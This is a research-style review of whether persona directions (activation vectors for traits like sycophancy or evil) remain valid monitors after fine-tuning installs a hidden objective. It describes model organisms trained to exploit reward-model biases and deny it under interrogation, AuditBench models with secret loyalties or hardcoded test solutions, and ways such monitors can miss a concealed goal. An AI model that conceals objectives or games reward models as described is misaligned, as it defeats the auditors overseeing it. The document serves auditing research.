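# Stability of persona directions when fine-tuning installs a hidden objective

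## Persona directions, hidden objectives and what stability means

A persona direction is a vector in a language model's activation space (the space of numbers the model computes as it processes text). It separates responses that show a character trait, such as sycophancy or malice, from responses that lack it. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". Researchers use these directions to monitor a model during training, filter unsafe training data, and change the model's behaviour by editing its internals.

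Each direction comes from one model, the reference model, and developers usually want to apply it to later versions of that model. This works only if the direction still means the same thing after further training. That condition matters most when training has given the model a goal that its answers don't reveal, because developers then have more reason to rely on measurements of its internals.

The word "persona" has no settled definition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses it for the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) use it for a single behavioural disposition, which they describe in words and score with a rubric. Persona directions fit this narrower definition, since each one tracks a single trait and a whole character would take many.

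### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it:

h(next layer) = h + F(h)

Here h is the activation and F is the layer's computation, which also uses the activations of earlier tokens. Because layers add to their input instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, where one component writes a vector and later components read it.

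A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can speak of directions in that space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to such directions, with the distance along a direction giving the concept's strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to early word models, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". But a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis proposes that it does so with overlapping directions. If so, a measurement along a sycophancy direction will also pick up a little of any other concept whose direction is at less than a right angle to it.

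To obtain a persona direction v, researchers average the activations over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that lack it, and subtract. Two quantities then do most of the work. The projection of an activation h onto v is the length of the component of h that lies along v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A higher projection means more of the trait, if the direction works. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v measures how nearly they point the same way:

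cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for identical orientations and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random have a cosine that typically differs from zero by about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which sounds like a poor match, yet it lies far outside what chance would give. (Real activations do not spread evenly over the space, so unrelated traits can also have cosines well above the random figure.)

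Steering turns the measurement into an intervention. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at one layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the rule

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model they are steering. The coefficient c is therefore a fraction of the normal activation size, and the same c means a comparable push in two models whose activations differ in scale. If adding a sycophancy direction makes the answers more sycophantic, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour and does more than correlate with it.

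### How fine-tuning changes a model

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make supplied text, usually example answers to prompts, more probable. The other main approach uses preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers labelled good or bad. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language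 model to score highly on it. Where the reward model is wrong, the language model can get a high score for an answer that no person would prefer.

Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, an adapter of rank 64 has one sixty-fourth as many values to train as the full matrix. The correction can only change that matrix's output within the same 64-dimensional subspace for every input, although later layers may turn a small change there into a large change in behaviour. Adapters can be added together, which lets researchers train one stage on top of another.

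### A model trained to exploit its reward model

A hidden objective is a goal that training has installed in a model and that the model pursues without admitting it when asked. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal that it did so, and four human teams then investigated it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed flaw a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals in biology. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt this model organism in the same three stages on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

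The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour, for example, answers that recommend films, write numbers with needless decimal places, or urge the reader to vote. At this point the model had only read about the biases.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on the information in the documents. The original team used example answers followed by reinforcement learning. The replication used DPO, pairing answers that exploited many of the applicable biases with answers that exploited few. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues kept five biases out of this training, so the model had been exposed to them only through the documents, yet it came to exploit them more often as well. This is the main reason to describe the model as having an objective rather than a collection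 of habits. A version that the team trained only on example answers generalised less well.

The third stage was concealment training. An automated interrogator provoked confessions, and the researchers used DPO to favour answers that hid the objective over answers that revealed it. The interrogator had obtained confessions readily before this stage, but the rate then fell to near zero, even when the interrogator was given the hidden objective or wrote the opening words of the model's reply. The model still exploited the biases as often as before.

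In one exchange from the replication, a user asks why an explanation of photosynthesis gave a figure both as a percentage and as odds, and why it ended by recommending documentaries. Before concealment training, the model attributes both to biases in reward models and adds that these models penalise answers that admit this. After the training, it describes the odds as just a helpful way to express probabilities and the documentaries as valuable suggestions.

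This objective is hard to match to a character trait. The researchers call it "reward model sycophancy", but most of the behaviour has little to do with flattering or agreeing with the user, which is what a sycophancy direction tracks. The denials are easier to match, since they look like dishonesty.

### AuditBench

With only one model organism, researchers cannot tell whether a finding depends on that model's goal or on how it was trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore releases 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of two ways of installing it and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The main set starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the team also trained variants of the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

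Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 transcripts in which an assistant displays it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations that keep the model normal elsewhere. The other half learned from 40,000 documents reporting fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. These models acquired the behaviour from descriptions alone, with no demonstrations during installation.

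For the concealment stage, the researchers collected prompts that had led models to confess and had another model rewrite the answers without the revealing parts. They trained some models to imitate the cleaned answers and others with KTO, which also pushes the model away from the original confessions. Both groups also trained on chat examples that display the behaviour, so even the models that had learned it from documents saw demonstrations at this stage. Models trained with KTO concealed their behaviour better, and those trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on transcripts. All 56 continued to show their behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama model. The researchers trained a separate adapter for concealment while keeping the installation adapter frozen, then added the two together. In principle, an investigator could therefore measure a direction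 after installation and again after concealment to find out which stage moved it.

The behaviours differ greatly in how closely they resemble traits for which researchers have directions. "Flattery" and "Defer-To-Users" (agreeing with users who are wrong) are close to sycophancy. "Secret Loyalty", a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, has no obvious counterpart, and neither does "Hardcode Test Cases", in which the model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. In "Contextual Optimism", the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. This behaviour might show up clearly along a positivity direction in those researchers' conversations, but it would not show up in an average over ordinary prompts.

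Two features of AuditBench's design limit what it can show about persona directions. The researchers taught every behaviour as belonging to a named fictional model, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", and the system prompt used in testing identifies the model as PRISM-4. Because the model learns the hidden behaviour as part of a character, methods that look for character traits may have an advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that models trained this narrowly and explicitly may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

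### Three questions about stability

A persona direction can be "stable" under fine-tuning in any of three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

- **Orientation.** Does the direction still point the same way? To find out, researchers run the extraction again on the fine-tuned model and measure the angle between the re-extracted direction and the original one.
- **Function.** Does the frozen direction, which is the original one applied unchanged, still read and steer the trait? Its projections should rise with the amount of the trait in a response, and adding it should change the behaviour.
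- **Relevance.** Does the trait have anything to do with the hidden objective?

A direction can keep its function after turning a long way. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the earliest directions they could extract had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Those early directions nevertheless steered the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, found something similar for reading: *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, although tuning rearranges the geometry. (Equal readability does not guarantee that a classifier fitted to the base model would work unchanged on the tuned one.)

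Conversely, projections can shift while the direction stays the same. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation. The new direction is the difference between two averages, and b appears in both, so it cancels and the cosine between the old and new directions is 1. But the projection of every response moves by (b · v) / ‖v‖, so an alarm whose threshold was set on the reference model will fire too often or too seldom.

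A persona direction that keeps its orientation and function may still not be relevant to the hidden objective. For example, a sycophancy direction might not have turned at all and might still steer perfectly in the model that exploits reward-model biases. If that model inserts a film recommendation into an answer about photosynthesis, the projection may well stay low, and correctly so, because the answer is not sycophantic. An auditor who took the low projection as evidence that the model had no hidden objective would be mistaken, and no improvement to the direction could prevent that mistake.

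### Two expectations

One theory gives reasons to expect good results on all three questions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting human text requires it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. The base model should therefore already contain what *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) calls the "ingredients" of the later persona, and directions for that persona's traits should survive post-training.

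A fair amount of evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues (2025) on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. One internal feature largely controlled the effect and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The OLMo-3 results provide similar evidence. Directions from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining still steered the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, although preference training weakened the effect. None of that post-training was meant to install a hidden objective, so the results support persistence only under ordinary training.

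The theory also suggests which persona directions are relevant. It predicts that training on an example will move the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss a model trained to claim ignorance of instructions it has received, and they expect it to become more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, training a model to conceal an objective should shift it along a dishonesty direction, even when the objective itself matches no trait.

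The opposing view is that a model can learn a goal without any change in the character it presents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out several versions of this view themselves and say they are unsure which is right. On the "shoggoth" view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. The more modest "router" view is that post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve some result, such as keeping users engaged, even though none of the characters has that goal.

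The router example poses a problem for anyone relying on a dishonesty direction. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case Bob's denial is sincere. The system still deceives the user, but no character in it is lying, so there may be no dishonesty for the direction to detect.

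The evidence on this side is more indirect. Earlier studies found some features that exist only in post-trained models. In one study these were under 1% of the total, but a narrow objective might not need many. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also concede that features inherited from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would be overestimating how much carries over. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions. In ordinary conversations, the models' output stayed almost identical to that of the original models. This shows that a loyalty can be largely confined to narrow conditions, although a model isn't presenting a harmless character when it encourages political violence.

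Other work questions how much a model's character explains its behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current systems mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning and doubts that coherent bad goals cause it. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that selecting a persona has worked well so far but calls the theory incomplete. The last two argue from general observation and do not test persona directions.

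The two expectations disagree less about orientation and function than their advocates' language suggests. A model with a goal outside its character could keep every inherited trait direction working, because the goal doesn't require the character to change. They differ mostly on relevance, so a direction that has barely turned is compatible with both.

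## Extracting a direction and choosing the reference model

Every test of stability starts with a direction that researchers extracted from one model with one set of prompts, and both choices limit what later comparisons can show. If two directions extracted from an unchanged model differ, a similar difference after fine-tuning is no evidence that fine-tuning changed the direction.

### The procedure

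Later papers closely follow the method of Chen and colleagues. Researchers write pairs of contrasting instructions. For sycophancy, one might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other might ask for an honest opinion. Each instruction goes in a chat model's system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation and sets the model's role. The model then answers neutral questions, so any difference between the two sets of answers should come from the instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined five pairs of instructions with 20 questions, for 100 combinations per trait.

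The model answers each question under both instructions. A second language model, the judge, then gives every answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 50 for both coherence and showing the intended character. Without this filter, the averages would include refusals and answers that ignored the instruction. The choice of judge seems to matter little, because when the team replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the recipe on a larger scale, with 240 traits and 2,400 answers under each kind of instruction. It drops traits for which too few pairs of instructions moved the score by at least 50 points.

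Next, the researchers record the activations at a layer l for each remaining answer and average them over its tokens. The persona direction is then the difference of means:

v(l) = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(l, x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(l, x)

The first sum is over D⁺, the set of answers that show the trait, and the second is over D⁻, the set of answers that lack it. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the sizes of these sets, and h(l, x) is the average activation over the tokens of answer x.

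The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions. It can also remove a hidden behaviour. If a fine-tuned model recommends films in both its sycophantic and its honest answers, the recommendations contribute equally to both averages and cancel out in the re-extracted direction.

The recipe yields a direction at every layer, so researchers have to choose one. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested two open models and found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), persona directions change structure at one particular layer and then keep the same orientation through the last layer. A comparison of a model before and after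 fine-tuning should therefore use the same layer in both versions, preferably one after that change.

The last step is a steering check. The researchers add the direction while the model answers new questions, and the judge scores the answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each direction with random vectors of the same strength and with vectors computed from the same answers with the labels shuffled. The real directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large. The control vectors for sycophancy usually lowered the sycophancy score. Since even an arbitrary vector can change a trait's score, a steering check without controls can be misleading.

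A model can have the trait and still give a weak result in the steering check, because a difference of means is often not the strongest method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted directions with trained shifts across 18 models and nine behaviours, some of them text transformations such as a cipher. The best extracted direction scored 0.17 on average, against 0.68 for the trained shift. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tests persona traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means reached a trait score of 49.8, and the best trained vector reached 89.0 at the same level of coherence. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the difference of means scored slightly higher than every trained vector of the same kind.

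### Reading one token or the whole response

Some researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt instead of averaging over the response. The model computes this activation just before it writes its first word, and it can draw on everything in the prompt. The reading is quick, and two models can receive exactly the same text. If each model writes its own response, a change in the average may come from the different words as well as from a change in how the model represents them. (Researchers can avoid this problem by running both models over the same prewritten responses.)

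*SYNC* (2026) argues for averaging over response tokens because a character trait shows in a response as a whole more than in any one token. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tests a similar idea on directions for human values. Directions from all response tokens raised the value scores more than directions from only the first, middle or last five. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) also finds a stronger effect from averaging than from using the last token, although it averages over the prompt rather than the response.

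Reading a single token is also easy to get wrong. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a fixed position often fell on padding or the end-of-sequence marker, so the researchers had to locate the right token separately for each model. Chat models wrap each turn in a template of extra tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of these tokens differs between models and can change the best position. A base model has no such template, so its last prompt token has no exact counterpart in a chat model.

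In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared directions read at the last prompt token with directions read at the answer token, using Llama 2 7B Chat, 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and seven prompt designs. Directions for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across the designs, yet no design consistently steered better than the others. Changing the prompt and reading position can therefore make two directions from one unchanged model look almost unrelated. The answers were only one token long, so the experiment does not test averaging over a full response.

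Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so extracting a direction from them also requires deciding whether to include those steps in the average. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens that follow the reasoning. If a model's hidden objective appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer, this average could miss the most informative tokens.

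### Directions from pretraining

Unfinished base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted the method. They described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then had the model continue a sentence about, for example, Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They repeated this at 17 checkpoints in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

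At the first two checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not show the trait. At the third, 0.22% of the way through pretraining, the team obtained working directions for every trait except humour. The directions may exist earlier, since the recipe only works once the model writes coherent text. Their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining started at 0.3 and rose steadily, and the directions changed most early in training.

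These early directions steer the finished chat model only weakly. The earliest evil direction raised the judge's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. The earliest impoliteness direction had no detectable effect, and the earliest sycophancy direction added 4.7 points. Directions from the end of pretraining worked better. The table shows how much steering changed the trait score after each stage of post-training, using either a direction from the final base model or one extracted from the model being steered. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

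| Trait | Source of the direction | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Base model | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Evil | Steered model | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Sycophancy | Base model | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Sycophancy | Steered model | +41.5 | +26.1 | +20.1 |
| Impoliteness | Base model | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Impoliteness | Steered model | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
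| Humour | Base model | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Humour | Steered model | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |

The base model's directions lost about half their effect at the DPO stage for every trait except sycophancy, where the loss was smaller. Reinforcement learning changed their effect little, except for humour. These were ordinary training stages, so a similar loss of steering strength in a suspect model would not be a sign of a hidden objective.

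The steered model's own direction had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from the prompt format, because the base directions came from sentences about Alex and the post-trained models answered in chat format. The exception was impoliteness after supervised fine-tuning, where the model's own direction had no significant effect and the base model's direction added 20 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the weak result to the polite example answers used in that stage. The two impoliteness results also used different layers and steering strengths, so their sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, a frozen direction can apparently work where re-extraction gives a poor one.

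The team repeated the study on a second open model, Apertus-8B, and found larger differences between traits. Directions from the end of its pretraining raised sycophancy and impoliteness in the chat version by almost 30 points each, but evil by only 4.5 points.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction from OLMo-3 in two other ways, using short dialogues and stories in place of character descriptions. The cosine between any two of the three directions was below 0.5, yet each could steer the model in formats other than its own. The directions also produced somewhat different kinds of evil, with more retaliation for wounded pride when the direction came from descriptions and more harm in the name of ideals when it came from dialogues. An investigator who used stories for the base model and system prompts for the fine-tuned model could therefore find a cosine below 0.5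 even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

### Sample size and the active persona

Even with identical prompts, a direction computed from a limited number of answers contains noise. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs of examples and compared it with directions from random subsets. With 100 pairs, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 for most datasets, and with 150 pairs it exceeded 0.95.

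These figures make the directions look somewhat more stable than they are, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If a dataset only just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs, and sampling noise is the only cause of the difference, two directions from separate sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76 even if the model had not changed. Before attributing a similar figure to fine-tuning, researchers need to correct for noise, or at least extract the direction twice from the unchanged model.

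Braun found that explicit instructions to show the behaviour reduce the noise considerably. When the prompts contained such instructions and the reading came from the last prompt token, most datasets exceeded 0.95 with 10 pairs. The persona recipe also uses instructions, so it may need fewer examples than the main result suggests. But the judge's filter removes some answers, and it removes most of them when the model rarely displays the trait. The re-extracted direction is then noisier, so its cosine with the frozen direction falls even if the underlying direction has not changed.

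A trait's direction also depends on the character the model is playing during extraction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports extracting the same traits while prompts made the model adopt different personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness varied with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits. They also corresponded to differences in how well the directions steered and detected the trait. The paper concludes that directions from the default assistant may work less well as a model moves away from that character.

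*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides partial evidence against this. The researchers trained one direction on the Assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer the model under six personas. Reversing the steering raised the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95, and every persona responded. In open-ended conversations, though, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A direction trained on one persona can thus influence another persona but affect it differently.

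Some models, such as those in AuditBench, learned their hidden behaviour as part of a named character. For these models, a direction extracted with that name in the system prompt may differ from one extracted without it. Researchers should use the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, and ideally test with and without the name.

### When the model will not show the trait

Re-extraction depends on the fine-tuned model producing clear examples of the trait. If the model refuses, D⁺ is empty and the formula gives no direction. A model that has gone through concealment training might produce the trait openly when instructed to, while its covert behaviour looks quite different. The recipe would then give a direction only for the open display.

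Zeng and colleagues looked for such failures across 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the recipe gave no usable examples. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. Evil was a separate case in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil examples.

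A steering check can also fail when a model already displays a trait almost all the time, as with the natural traits, because even a working direction has little room to raise the score. Fine-tuning can cause this. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), training on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. For such a model, subtracting the direction and checking whether the trait declines is a more informative test.

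Zeng and colleagues used AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b that puts completing a task ahead of honesty and consent, to generate evil answers. Its answers had an average evil score of 55.6, compared with 3.8 for the contrasting set. The researchers extracted an evil direction from these answers and added it to the original gpt-oss-20b, which reached an average evil score of 61.6 at the best combination of layer and strength. The remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning, which began to move towards harmful content, then flagged it and changed course.

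The standard deviation of that score was 44.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so most answers must have scored near one end or the other. The steering therefore seems to have worked fully on some answers and hardly at all on others. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect was specific to this direction. They also used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own answers. The experiment is good evidence that two related models can share a usable direction even when only one of them will display the trait, but it is weaker evidence about hidden objectives because neither model had been trained to conceal one.

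The formula works equally well on responses that the model under study did not write, provided that the model processes them, although its activations may differ between reading evil text and producing it. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a method for obtaining a direction in a new model without trait examples for that model. The method extracts the direction from several other models, expresses it relative to a shared set of anchor texts, and reconstructs it in the new model from that model's activations on the anchors. The reconstructed direction still needs a steering check in the new model.

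### Which model to use as the reference

Researchers can take the frozen direction from the base model, from a released chat model, or from the last checkpoint they trust.

The main advantage of a base model is that it predates post-training, so an objective that arose in post-training cannot have influenced its directions. It is also less likely to refuse to write harmful examples. In the OLMo study, 72% of the pairs that the base model generated from descriptions of an evil character passed the filter. The disadvantage is that a base model differs more from the final model. It needs different prompts, and its directions steered the final OLMo chat model less strongly than that model's own directions did.

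Chat models follow system prompts and share a conversation format with the models fine-tuned from them, which makes the two extractions easier to match. However, chat models may refuse to display the traits that matter most for safety, as gpt-oss-20b did. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* warns that persona directions may partly overlap with refusal. If so, a change in a model's projection along the evil direction might reflect a change in how readily it refuses. A released chat model has also been through several stages of training, any of which could have introduced the objective an auditor is looking for.

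The last trusted checkpoint is the most recent version that developers have independent reasons to believe is free of the objective. It is often a chat model itself, and it has the fewest unrelated differences from the suspect model of any available reference. With a model organism, the choice is easy because researchers know exactly when they installed the objective. With an ordinary model, developers may not know when an objective first appeared. If they choose a checkpoint that already has it, they may see little change and be falsely reassured. If they choose one that is too early, the comparison will also include the effects of ordinary post-training.

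The last trusted checkpoint is usually the best main reference, because comparing against it best isolates the effect of the training in question. If researchers are unsure whether they can trust that checkpoint, a base-model direction is a useful second measurement. To keep the two comparisons consistent, they should run the same prewritten responses through all the models and use the same layer and reading position. If the trusted checkpoint refuses to show a trait, they can take a direction from a less restricted related model, as Zeng and colleagues did, and test it against random vectors before using it.

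## Predicting trait change from the training data

Researchers with a persona direction and a reference model can score a dataset before training a model on it. If the answers in the data lie further along a sycophancy direction than the model's own answers, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues proposed this forecast together with persona directions. In later tests, similar scores ranked datasets of the same kind fairly well but were worse at comparing datasets of different kinds. None of those tests used data built to install a hidden objective.

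### Projection difference

For each training prompt x, researchers take the answer y from the dataset and have the reference model write its own answer y′. They then run the reference model over both answers and compare the two projections on the frozen direction v:

d(x) = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / ‖v‖

Here h(x, y) is the average activation over the answer y, given the prompt x. A dataset's projection difference is the average of d(x) over its prompts.

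The model's own answer is the baseline because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it would already write. For example, warm replies to people in distress may lie far along a sycophancy direction, but if the model already writes equally warm replies, training on them should change it little. The dataset's answer and the model's own answer also follow the same prompt, so subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of the prompt's topic.

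This baseline is slow because the reference model has to write an answer to every prompt. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measured 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds for projecting the training answers alone. At those rates, a million examples would take about 39 hours with the baseline and 16 without it.

Kowal and colleagues also derived the score from influence functions, which estimate how much one training example changes a model's output without retraining the model. They replaced the output with the projection of a test prompt's activation on v. After dropping a correction for the curvature of the training loss, they obtained

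influence ≈ vᵀ M g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on the training example. The matrix M describes how a change on that example carries over to the test prompt. Two further simplifications give the projection difference. The first sets M to the identity matrix, and the second replaces g with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer.

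Setting M to the identity means assuming that training has the same effect on every prompt as on the training prompts. This assumption is doubtful for a hidden objective that appears only under narrow conditions. The score may correctly describe how training shifts the model on some prompts and still be wrong about its behaviour on others.

### Tests of the forecast

Kowal and colleagues tested the score by filtering data and retraining on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the retrained model's trait score. Projection methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training topic was close to the test questions, as with medical advice and the evil direction. On the mathematics mistakes, projecting the training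 answers alone sometimes failed completely. Projection difference could still work there, but less reliably than the slower gradient-based methods.

When the team filtered a real collection of assistant conversations, plain projection without the baseline gave the best overall result. Training on the safest 5% of the data produced an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the full dataset, and the instruction-following score was the same. These experiments show that projections can rank examples within a dataset, which is easier than predicting how much a whole dataset will change a model.

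Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closer to testing that prediction. They fine-tuned models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness in each domain. When they trained on mathematics, the share of answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. They also projected all 20 datasets onto eight persona directions in a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had not fine-tuned.

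Within each domain, the dishonesty projection generally rose with wrongness. The median rank correlation was 0.80, although each domain had only five datasets. Across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty projection's correlation with measured misalignment was only 0.05, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. One problem was that the domains started from different levels, and even the most wrong sports answers stayed below zero on the dishonesty direction.

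The forecast partly failed, but this was not a clean test of projection difference because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not subtract the projection of the model's own answers, which might have removed some of the differences between domains. They also compared the dishonesty projection with broad misalignment, so we don't know whether it would have predicted dishonesty itself. The machiavellianism figure is encouraging, but a developer would have needed to know in advance which direction to trust.

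A second experiment in the same study is harder to dismiss. The researchers taught models single false facts, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union, using two sets of answers for each fact. They generated one set by instructing a model to answer incorrectly, and the other by giving it a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They removed both prompts before training. On one standard set of questions, models trained on the deliberately incorrect answers were more misaligned than models trained on the other set, for all 12 facts.

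Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of a matching dataset of true answers from that of each false dataset. Both kinds of false data scored higher than the true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. The directions detected falsehood that two content filters had almost entirely missed, but did not predict which dataset would do more damage. Damage depended on how strongly the model still represented the true fact after training. The correlation was 0.96 for the data made by instruction, but the strength of that representation can't be measured before training.

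Forecasters can also predict trait change by reading the training data as text. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as deception. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a forecaster scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Leading models scored 0.48 to 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A system that combined an AI auditor's ratings of the data with the failure's usual frequency and the model's prior tendency scored 0.80. That score is a useful baseline for projection difference, especially since text-based forecasts don't require access to the model's activations.

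Testing a forecast also requires a control, because trait scores can change even when the training data has nothing to do with the trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for particular animals shifted even when the training data came from a model with no such preference. The preferences that were strongest at the start fluctuated most. A rise in a trait score after training therefore only weakly supports a forecast unless it is larger than the rise after training on comparable neutral data.

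### Averages and individual scores

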